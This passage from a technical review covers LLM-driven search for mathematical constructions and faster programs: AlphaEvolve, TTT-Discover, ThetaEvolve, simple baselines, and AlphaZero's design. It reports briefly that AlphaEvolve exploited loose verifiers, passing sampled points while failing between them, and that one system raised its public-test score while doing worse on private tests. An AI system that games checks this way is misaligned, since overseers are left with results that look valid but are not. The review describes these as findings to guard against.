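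These methods work when the matrix entries are numbers but not when the entries are themselves matrices, so they cannot be applied recursively. Multiplying out the right side of Winograd's identity gives y₂x₂ where the left side has x₂y₂, and these are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote, but Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), leaves out the distinction and describes Strassen's method as the best previously known.

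The narrower claim is sound, because AlphaEvolve's method was the first recursive one for complex numbers to use fewer than 49 multiplications. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a recursive method with 47 in 2022, but it worked only in arithmetic with two elements, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method also multiplies real matrices, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed this drawback by converting the method into an equivalent one whose weights are ordinary fractions.

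### Dozens of problems at once

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known constructions in about 75% of cases and improved on them in about 20%. Many of the matched constructions probably cannot be improved. The team chose problems that suited the method, so the 20% is not an estimate of AlphaEvolve's success rate on open problems in general. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made progress and advised on how to state them.

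These two mathematicians then worked with members of the DeepMind team on a longer study, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). It covers 67 problems, including some on which AlphaEvolve did worse than earlier work. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved it on several. The researchers accept that experts using conventional methods could probably have found some of the improvements. But they argue that AlphaEvolve can take on large classes of problems without much expert supervision of each one. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

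AlphaEvolve did best when a slightly better object received a slightly better score, and when it could work on a family of related problems such as packings. Tao wrote on his blog that it did less well in analytic number theory, where it failed to exploit the structure of the problem even when experts gave it hints.

AlphaEvolve also exploited loose verifiers. Some problems require a function to stay above zero throughout an interval, but a simple verifier can test only a limited number of points. The search could then find functions that passed at those points but dipped below zero between them. Such a function gets a high score without being a solution, and the more thoroughly a system searches, the more likely it is to find one. Georgiev and colleagues therefore consider verifier design critical to the quality of the results.

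#### From examples to general rules

Most of these runs searched for one good object of a given size. Georgiev and colleagues also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that would work at every size, and scored each program over a range of sizes. They hoped AlphaEvolve would find a pattern in its solutions for small sizes and extend it.

This was harder, but it worked on the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. In the three-by-three grid used earlier for cap sets, where lines wrap around the edges, there are four directions, and seven of the nine points are enough. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for larger cases. The researchers gave the construction to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which proved it correct and worked out a formula for its size. Another Google system, AlphaProof,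 then translated the proof into Lean.

Tao carried the work further on two other problems, the Nikodym problem, which is closely related to Kakeya, and an arithmetic version of Kakeya. AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired him to write a paper on each. The arithmetic constructions came from the ordinary search programs, which are hard to interpret, but people could still study the constructions themselves.

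### New bounds for Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest group size that guarantees either r people who all know each other or s people who are all strangers to each other. If five people sit around a table and each knows only the two neighbours, no three all know each other and no three are all strangers. R(3,3) is therefore at least 6, and its exact value is 6. For larger r and s, mathematicians often know only a range, and they can raise the lower end by finding a larger group that avoids both patterns.

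Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to raise nine of these lower bounds. Five rose by one, including R(3,13), which went from 60 to 61. The largest gain was for R(4,19), from 213 to 219. AlphaEvolve also matched the best known bound for 26 other pairs. The paper's table includes only pairs for which AlphaEvolve matched or beat the record, so it doesn't show how often AlphaEvolve fell short.

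A group either avoids both patterns or does not, so checking validity alone gives a search little information about how close it is to a solution. Nagda and colleagues had each program return two groups, so that it could get credit for coming close to a larger solution before finding one. The first group had to be valid and scored one point per person, with the points doubled for equalling the record and quadrupled for beating it. The second could be larger and contain some forbidden patterns. It earned up to half a point more, depending on how few forbidden patterns it had compared with a random group of the same size.

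All nine of AlphaEvolve's record-breaking programs started from a known kind of structure. Seven used circular arrangements, in which whether two people know each other depends only on how far apart they sit, as in the example with five people. The other two used arrangements based on number theory, and one of these, for R(4,13), was the same starting point Geoffrey Exoo and Milos Tatarevic had used to set the previous record. The programs then improved these arrangements in their own ways. The program for R(3,13), for example, adds one person at a time and tries several rules for choosing whom the newcomer knows.

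Each program failed on the others' problems, even when the researchers ran it for a long time. So AlphaEvolve found a collection of specialised searches rather than a new general method for Ramsey numbers. For the two easiest pairs it did not search, because the model wrote out the answer from memory.

### Evolution or plain sampling

Most reports on these systems focus on the best results and include no comparison with simpler methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes that comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Its simplest method asks a model for many programs independently and keeps the best. A second method works in rounds and shows the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, whatever their scores.

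The comparison used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, to represent evolutionary search because Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Plain sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four problems.

As a harder test of whether these methods would have made the discoveries, the table compares their results with the records from before AlphaEvolve, as reported in the white paper. Higher is better except where marked.

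| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
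| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower is better) | 12.890 | 12.889 | 12.889 | 12.889 | 12.889 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (Heilbronn) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 2.6360 | 2.632 | 2.6359 |

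Plain sampling would have broken two of the nine records, while sampling in rounds and ShinkaEvolve would each have broken four. Simple methods are therefore competitive with ShinkaEvolve on a small budget, but they do not account for all of AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the comparison does not show that evolution explains the rest. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and point to later work on proving theorems in which a very simple loop competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

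The widest gap is on the problem about spheres. ShinkaEvolve, which builds on its best programs, did worse than plain sampling here, so evolution alone was not enough on this budget. Gideoni and colleagues had expected repeated improvement to help, because models usually answer this problem by writing out an arrangement directly and do not at first build on known ones.

The choice of model may also matter. The sampling methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a generation newer than AlphaEvolve's models and reasons at length before it answers. If better training lets a model write a good search program on the first attempt, evolution is less necessary. That would be a contribution from RLVR, but testing it would require running the same experiment with a model without that training.

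Georgiev and colleagues compared two models, one of which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token as the other. On an autocorrelation problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but could still beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that used both, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions added variety. A better model therefore seems to matter more on harder problems, though the two models differed in much more than reinforcement learning.

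*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Much of what AlphaEvolve did therefore does not depend on Google's own software.

#### How the problem is posed

Gideoni and colleagues improved the bound for the uncertainty inequality mainly by reformulating the problem. With the original formulation, every method in their table reached 0.3521, just below the earlier 0.3523. They then rewrote the problem so that the programs searched a wider class of functions that was also easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, all their methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as that from the original search.

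Hints in the prompt can also help. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with expert advice, compared with one of three when the prompt contained little beyond the problem itself. This is only suggestive, because a split this favourable would occur by chance one time in five if the advice made no difference. Georgiev and colleagues also observed that a good formulation, or a mention of a relevant theorem, could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck.

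*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work on finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Often the experts discovered a missing constraint only when they saw a result that broke it. These months may not contradict the few hours of preparation that Georgiev and colleagues report, since setting up a first run may well take hours, while learning from disappointing runs what to ask for could take much longer.

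#### What the edits change

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four open systems on 16 mathematics and programming tasks, with 100 rounds in each run. They used a language model to sort every edit to the programs into nine types. The most common type was tuning numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure, made it faster or brought in an outside software library were more likely to raise the score.

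About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. In the mathematics tasks, the best program was typically six edits away from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds contributed nothing to it directly. Some failed attempts may still have helped by showing the model what not to do.

A higher score did not always mean a better program. On one programming problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606. These results may not apply to AlphaEvolve, because it was not one of the four systems tested and the runs were short.

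### New objects from familiar ideas

AlphaEvolve has mostly found better numbers and objects for problems that people had already defined. Georgiev and colleagues say it does best on constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had found because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long.

Its most widely used discovery is easy to examine in this way. Google needed a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

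−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other considerations. A machine on which the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75, because running out of memory first would leave processor capacity that nobody could use. According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The formula appears to be new, but engineers have long tried to use both resources evenly.

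The program that found the 48-multiplication method is similar. Novikov and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with several original ideas in the program, but random noise, penalties and gradually changing settings are standard tools of numerical optimisation. Both the combination and the resulting method were new.

A few results are stronger candidates for a new idea. Nagda and colleagues found no precedent for the search strategy that AlphaEvolve used for R(4,10), although the strategy combined several known techniques and only matched the existing bound. The general construction for the Kakeya problem goes further than a single record because it covers infinitely many cases and comes with a proof. But mathematicians had already asked for such constructions, and the verifier rewarded AlphaEvolve for making them smaller.

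## Reinforcement learning on a single open problem

AlphaEvolve's models keep the same weights throughout a search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that updates the weights during the search, using the verifier's scores as rewards. This is a form of test-time training, which means updating a model's weights on the problem it is trying to solve. TTT-Discover applies RLVR to problems whose best answer nobody knows. The paper also compares the same search on the same budget with and without weight updates, a comparison that reports on FunSearch and AlphaEvolve lack.

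Most of the experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning. The comparisons therefore show what further training on one problem adds to such a model, not what RLVR as a whole adds to a base model.

### How the search and the training fit together

A run begins with a store of simple solutions, such as random constructions for a mathematics problem or a slow but correct program for a graphics processor (GPU). It then repeats a cycle 50 times. A selection rule picks eight solutions from the store, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve each one, writing out its reasoning and then code. The verifier scores the results, which go into the store, and training updates the weights once. To save memory, the update changes only a small set of added weights. A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt.

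The selection rule, called PUCT, gives each stored solution the score

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

and picks those with the highest scores. Q is the best result that any attempt starting from this solution has reached. P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store, n counts how often the search has already built on this one or its descendants, T is the total for all solutions, and c sets how strongly the rule favours neglected ones. Most versions of PUCT use the average result for Q. Here, if 63 attempts to improve a program crash and the 64th sets a record, the program counts as an excellent starting point.

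### Rewarding the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, because people will use the trained model many times and want it to do well each time. A search for a new record needs only one good result. Suppose that one policy (a model with a particular set of weights) always scores 0.90, while another scores 0.50 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 0.95 in the other. The first has an average of 0.90 and the second an average of about 0.50. But the expected best score of the second policy in k attempts is

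0.95 − 0.45 × 0.99^k

which is higher than 0.90 once k reaches 219. With 512 attempts it is 0.947. If the record stands at 0.92, the first policy will never break it, and the second almost certainly will.

TTT-Discover therefore maximises the logarithm of the average of exp(β × reward), which gives extra weight to high rewards. Dividing the result by β puts it back on the scale of the rewards. With β = 2, the second policy scores 0.51, so the first still scores higher. With β = 200, the second scores 0.93. The second policy overtakes the first when β is about 92.

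The advantage of an attempt, leaving out a KL penalty, is

exp(β × reward) / (average of exp(β × reward)) − 1

The table shows this calculation for a group of 64 attempts with β = 100, alongside each reward minus the group's average.

| Reward | Number of attempts | Advantage when maximising the average | Advantage with β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | +0.24 | +51.6 |
| 0.90 | 32 | +0.19 | −0.65 |
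| 0.50 | 31 | −0.21 | −1.00 |

Maximising the average reinforces each of the 32 good attempts almost as strongly as the best one, so together the 32 dominate the update. GRPO would not change this, because it divides all three advantages by the same number. With the other objective, the model learns to produce fewer solutions that are merely good.

No single value of β suits a whole run. Late in a search, the best solutions may differ only in the fifth decimal place. On one mathematics problem, where the reward is 1 divided by the bound, a β of 2 would give a bound of 0.380876 only 0.04% more weight than one of 0.380906. Giving it ten times the weight would require a β of about 11,000, but a very large β makes the early updates unstable. TTT-Discover sets β separately for each starting point by limiting how far the reweighting may shift the model's distribution of attempts.

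Other researchers train directly for the expected highest reward among a fixed number of attempts, k. This objective, max@k, equals pass@k when every reward is 1 or 0. Dividing credit among the attempts is difficult because the highest reward depends on the whole group. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, calculate an attempt's credit by taking the average maximum reward over all sets of k attempts that include it and subtracting the average maximum over all sets of k that exclude it.

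Suppose k is 2 and three attempts score 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. Both pairs that include the best attempt have a maximum of 0.95, and the other pair has a maximum of 0.90, so the best attempt gets +0.05. The pairs that include the 0.90 attempt have maxima of 0.90 and 0.95, which average 0.925, and the pair without it has a maximum of 0.95. The 0.90 attempt therefore gets −0.025, the same as the 0.50 attempt.

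An earlier estimator, PKPO, credits each attempt with the average amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others. In the same example this gives 0, 0.20 and 0.25. The gradient is correct on average, but it is noisy because no attempt gets a negative advantage. When Takashiro and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model, their version reduced the variance of the gradient by 77% on average. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks with stored answers, it also raised pass@256 relative to PKPO, by 2.4% for the Llama model and 5.2% for a 7B Qwen model. The results suggest that some of the losses Yue and colleagues found at large k come from training for average reward, and that a different objective could reduce them.

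### Records in January 2026

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, so readers can count failures as well as successes. One of the problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. It asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal-sized sets, A and B, so that the most common difference between a member of A and a member of B occurs as few times as possible. Splitting the numbers 1 to 4 into {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while splitting them into {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces each difference only once. As n grows, the smallest possible count for the most common difference, divided by n, approaches a constant. Mathematicians know only that this constant lies between 0.379005 and the best upper bound so far, which a better construction can lower.

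The table compares TTT-Discover with the records at the time, with plain sampling, and with OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve. Plain sampling and OpenEvolve used the same model and the same number of attempts (25,600) as TTT-Discover but never updated the weights. Higher values are better except where marked.

| Problem | Earlier record | Plain sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
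| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 GPU, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | not run | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest 39 | 566,997 | 554,171 | not run | 567,062 |
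| AtCoder contest 58, millions | 848.37 | 772.43 | not run | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover broke six of these seven records. It also used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to match the best known packings of 26 and 32 circles in a square. In a second GPU contest, its programs were about 1% slower than the best human entry.

Many of the improvements are very small. The new bound on Erdős's problem beats AlphaEvolve's by 0.000048. That is 16 times AlphaEvolve's own gain over the human record, but it closes only 2.5% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. On AtCoder contest 39, a past programming competition, the winning margin is 65 points out of 567,000, and the search began from a program that would already have placed fifth.

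Plain sampling also broke the record on Erdős's problem, so a new result did not require weight updates. Its improvement over AlphaEvolve's result was a little over a third of TTT-Discover's. Gideoni and colleagues' plain sampling, with a different model and a budget of $20, had reached only 0.3811, which suggests that part of the difference between studies comes from the number of attempts.

The clearest success was on TriMul, a matrix operation in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, had held a contest to make TriMul run faster. TTT-Discover's program took 15% less time than the best human entry on an H100 GPU and less than half the time on an A100, even though the verifier had timed programs only on H100s.

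The contest's organisers said the program used much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better. It merges many small operations to move less data to and from memory, and uses a standard library for the large multiplications. They warned that its low-precision numbers, which the contest allowed, might cause errors in full-scale use.

The mathematical programs also relied on known methods. To improve the first autocorrelation inequality, the model mostly used linear programming, following an approach published by mathematicians in 2010. It then restricted the calculation to the constraints that mattered most, a common way to make such problems manageable. But the step functions that gave the new bounds were new. The function for Erdős's problem has 600 pieces and is asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's had 95 and was symmetric.

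### Training against search on the same budget

Plain sampling is a weak baseline for TTT-Discover because it cannot build on earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran eight versions of the method on TriMul, each with 25,600 attempts, to separate the effect of training from that of search. The times below come from their own test machine, so the full method's time differs slightly from the official one.

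| Weight updates | Starting points | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring the best, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Favouring the best, adaptive β | usually the best solution so far | 1,329 |
| Favouring the best, β fixed at 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Maximising the average | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Favouring the best, adaptive β | always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Maximising the average | always from scratch | 5,329 |
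| None | always from scratch | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions without any training made the best program 2.6 times as fast. Adding the full training made it another 1.7 times as fast, cutting the time from 2,061 to 1,203 microseconds. Of the eight versions, only the first two beat the best human time of 1,371 microseconds. On the same budget, the model broke the record on this problem only when it was trained.

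Training achieved very little without the rest of the design. It reduced the best time by at most 1.5% when the model always started from scratch, and by less than 4% when the model was trained to maximise the average reward, even with good starting points. Researchers who tested only standard RLVR would have concluded that training on the problem was almost useless.

The comparison covers one problem, with one result for each version, so it cannot show how much luck contributed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also acknowledge that more tuning could have helped the weaker versions. For the other problems, they tested the trained model only against plain sampling or OpenEvolve. On the single-cell data, OpenEvolve scored 0.70 against the trained model's 0.71, even though its long prompts left too little room for many of its answers to finish.

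A better model can also make up for the lack of training. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) retimed TTT-Discover's TriMul program with different software and got 1,262 microseconds. Under the same conditions, a program from CORAL, a search system that used the newer open model GLM-5.2 without changing its weights, took 1,180 microseconds. A program from K-Search, which used commercial models from OpenAI and Google, took 1,131. The systems had different budgets, so the comparison does not show which method is more efficient, but it does show that later models could reach this speed without any training on the problem.

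### Repeating the comparison with smaller models

The TriMul experiment was not repeated, but an earlier system was run several times. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combined an AlphaEvolve-style search with GRPO and tested it with and without weight updates. (This is not the Wang who led the work on *AUXSPEC*.) It used two small open models, the 1.5B ProRL model described earlier and an 8B Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. At each step, the model wrote 512 programs, 16 from each of 32 earlier ones.

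Most changes to a good program make it worse, so a model trained with GRPO can earn a safe reward by returning an earlier program unchanged. To prevent this shortcut, Wang and colleagues gave a negative reward to any program that matched one already in the store, even if the comments differed. On some problems they also stretched the range of scores near the record so that small improvements earned noticeably different rewards.

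The table gives the average of the best scores from three runs. The first two columns of results come from the same number of programs, and the last column comes from a longer search without training. The Hadamard problem asks for a 29 × 29 grid of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

| Model and problem | No training | With training | No training, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, circle packing | 2.0265 | 2.3498 | 2.0991 |
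| 1.5B, third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.6831 | 1.6412 | 1.6766 |
| 1.5B, Hadamard | 0.3264 | 0.4808 | 0.4920 |
| 8B, circle packing | 2.63542 | 2.63598 | 2.63595 |
| 8B, second autocorrelation inequality | 0.9411 | 0.9444 | 0.9418 |
| 8B, third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5498 | 1.5210 | 1.5491 |
| 8B, Hadamard | 0.5500 | 0.5696 | 0.5515 |

With the same number of programs, training gave a better average in all seven rows. When runs were paired by random seed, the trained version was ahead in 18 of 21 pairs, which would happen less than once in a thousand if training made no difference. This is good evidence that weight updates help this kind of search. The longer untrained runs produced three times as many programs with the 1.5B model and about one and a half times as many with the 8B model. The extra programs usually did not make up for the lack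 of training, although on the Hadamard problem they gave the untrained 1.5B model a slightly higher average.

The evidence that training helps is weaker near the best known scores. The 1.5B model gained the most, but its best packing scored 2.52, far from the 2.636 that stronger systems reach. On the Hadamard problem, both models scored far below the best known score of about 0.936. On circle packing, most of the 8B model's average gain comes from one untrained run that scored lower than the others. In the other two pairs of runs, the trained and untrained scores differ only in the seventh decimal place.

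The experiment favoured training in two ways. Counting programs leaves out the computation used to update weights, and Wang and colleagues adjusted the rewards to suit each model. Trained with the settings that worked for the 8B model, the 1.5B model achieved a best result of 1.6231 on the third autocorrelation inequality, worse than the 1.6155 it reached without training.

ThetaEvolve also set two records, but they provide little evidence about the effect of training. One was a packing whose radii add up to 2.63598308, less than one part in ten million above ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598283. Even without training, the 8B model beat AlphaEvolve's original packing. The other record lowered the bound for the first autocorrelation inequality from 1.503164 to 1.503133. The search for it started from AlphaEvolve's solution and made small changes, and the paper's list of settings includes no reinforcement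 learning runs for this problem.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B reached 1.50525 on that inequality, better than ThetaEvolve's 1.50681 from scratch, and attribute the difference to their objective and selection rule. But ThetaEvolve's figure came from a model with fixed weights, so the comparison is between training and no training. On the second inequality, where ThetaEvolve did train its model, TTT-Discover scored 0.9472 and ThetaEvolve 0.9469.

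### Why starting from scratch fails

In both systems, training from a fixed starting point was nearly useless, and in ThetaEvolve it did worse than searching without training. Wang and colleagues argue that the model will almost never write the best program in a single attempt, so it rarely earns a reward. With a store of earlier programs to build on, it can earn a reward for each improvement. The same reasoning accounts for FunSearch's success with fixed weights.

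Training can then speed up the search. In the earlier example, the winning program was ten improvements away and the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If training raises that chance to 1 in 100, the search needs about 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000. The chance of writing the final program from scratch rises from 10^−30 to 10^−20, which is still far too low for repeated sampling to find it. A pass@k test from the original prompt would therefore detect no difference between the trained and untrained models, even though the trained one searches ten times as fast.

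Jiang and colleagues trained only the 8B model that suggests what to change in a program. It learns from the scores, while GLM-5.2, whose weights stay fixed, writes the code. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, the system scored 91.89 with training and 84.85 without, using the same number of attempts. On TriMul, training reduced the runtime by 2.5%, from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds.

Another change had effects of similar size. Showing the small model another earlier solution alongside the one it was improving lowered the packing score to 82.12 but improved the TriMul time to 1,167 microseconds. With one result for each setting, it is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from the method rather than chance. The 8B model still did poorly after training when it had to write the whole program itself, scoring 41.63 on the packing puzzle and taking 9,665 microseconds on TriMul.

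Together, the three studies compare training with search using a model whose weights stay fixed, on six different problems. With the same number of attempts, training produced better results on all six. The differences ranged from a change in the seventh decimal place in some circle-packing runs to a program that ran 1.7 times as fast.

### "Reinforced" search without reinforcement learning

Some papers with "Reinforced" in their titles do not train a model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a carefully designed "reward signal", but the reward only decides which programs the search keeps and builds on. The team used OpenEvolve with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and two of Anthropic's Claude models, and did not update any weights. The paper contrasts this approach with TTT-Discover. It adapts its scoring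 rule from Nagda and colleagues' work on Ramsey numbers, which also has "Reinforced" in its title and used models with fixed weights.

Each Zarankiewicz number in the paper is the most 1s that a grid of 0s and 1s of a given size can hold without having three rows and three columns that cross only at 1s. A 3 × 3 grid can hold eight, since a single 0 anywhere is enough to prevent this. For larger grids, mathematicians often know an upper bound but no grid that reaches it. Bhan and colleagues found grids that reach the upper bound in three open cases, which settles those numbers. An 11 × 21 grid can hold at most 116 ones, an 11 × 22 grid 121, and a 12 × 22 grid 132.

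Bhan and colleagues also give lower bounds for 41 other sizes. They know of no earlier published bounds for these sizes, so the new bounds do not show that the system did better than people who had tried. The search found the best possible grid for only four of seven sizes with known answers, so some of the 41 bounds are probably below the true values. Each size cost between $15 and $30, far less than a run of TTT-Discover. The three exact values are further examples of new results obtained without RLVR on the problem.

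### What the model learns from one problem

TTT-Discover trains the model's weights only to find a single solution and does not use them after the run. Such a run can add to human knowledge without producing a more capable model. Wang and colleagues directly tested the separate question of whether the model has learned anything general.

They took the 1.5B model from the most successful of their three circle-packing runs, after 150 steps of training, and froze its weights. On circle packing, the frozen model improved programs faster than the original model and reached a better final score. On problems it had never trained on, it also did better on average than the original model, often matching models that had trained on those problems, though its best scores improved only slightly.

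Wang and colleagues tested whether training helped only by teaching the model to write its edits in the required format. They trained a model with a reward for any properly formatted change, whatever its score. On the third autocorrelation inequality, this model did no better than one without training, so format alone does not explain the benefit of training.

The transfer may still be quite narrow. Every problem in the set requires a short Python program that searches for a good numerical object within a time limit, and a small model has a lot of room to improve at writing such programs. It might do better on all of them by making fewer errors or choosing better optimisation routines, without learning anything about circles or autocorrelation. The experiment also used only the smaller model, and nobody has yet shown that training a large model on one open problem makes it better at breaking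 records on others.

All of these methods also need a score that reflects partial progress. If every attempt receives the same reward, every advantage in TTT-Discover is zero apart from the KL penalty, just as in GRPO. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name problems with rare or all-or-nothing rewards as the most important direction for future work. Proving a theorem earns an all-or-nothing reward, so Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also trains on easier variants of the theorem, some of which it can prove.

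## AlphaZero, AlphaProof and learning from machine-checked outcomes

AlphaProof takes its design from AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). People who expect reinforcement learning to take language models beyond human knowledge often cite AlphaZero as a precedent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero began with random play, using no human examples and no knowledge except the rules. Within 24 hours it played all three games at a superhuman level, and it beat a world-champion program in each.

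### How search improves on the network's own choice

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search then explores continuations one at a time. At each position it picks a move with PUCT, the rule that TTT-Discover uses to pick starting points. Here the rule scores a move by adding a bonus to the average value of the positions the move has led to. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability and for moves that the search has rarely tried.

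Suppose a position has two sensible moves, a capture and a quiet retreat. The network gives the capture a probability of 95%, but the capture leads to positions worth only 0.1, while the retreat leads to positions worth 0.5. If the constant c in the bonus is 1.5 and an untried move counts as worth 0, the search tries the capture 25 times before it tries the retreat. After that it mostly tries the retreat, which accounts for about 700 of the first 800 tries.

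Training moves the network's probabilities towards these shares, so the retreat, which the network had given 5%, now has a target of 88%. It also moves the network's estimate of the game's result towards the actual result. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better targets.

AlphaZero's search compares the alternatives at every move, so it can make a move more likely even if the network almost never chooses it and AlphaZero goes on to lose the game. GRPO has no such source of better training targets, so it makes an unusual step more likely only if the model takes that step in an answer that turns out to be right.

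### What games supply

In self-play, AlphaZero's opponent is always exactly as strong as AlphaZero, so the results remain informative as it improves. But a fixed set of problems does not get harder as a language model improves. With rewards of 1 and 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time, and zero when it always fails. A model trained on a fixed set can therefore run out of useful problems, as it nearly did in Wen and colleagues' repetition of the DAPO training, while the hardest ones remain unsolved.

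AlphaZero can also learn from the result of every game, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong.

The number of choices also affects how hard it is to search. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, and a Go position has at most 361 points to play on. Language models often choose each token from more than 100,000, and a single token is rarely a meaningful step in an argument. The rules of a game also determine exactly what position follows each move, so a search can try a move and take it back. Informal mathematics has no comparable rules for determining whether half a paragraph is making progress.

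AlphaZero's success was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls it remarkable that one design could learn three games, but points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Training starts from scratch for each new game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

Move 37, played by AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the most famous example of a machine surprising human experts. But AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so the move does not show what self-play can achieve alone. One strong move could also come from deep calculation without any new general idea.

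Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and the patterns of activity inside the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and to test whether people could learn them.

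They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a position where two versions of AlphaZero selected different moves as best. They then compared the continuation the search selected with others it rejected, and looked for a direction along which the selected continuation consistently scored higher.

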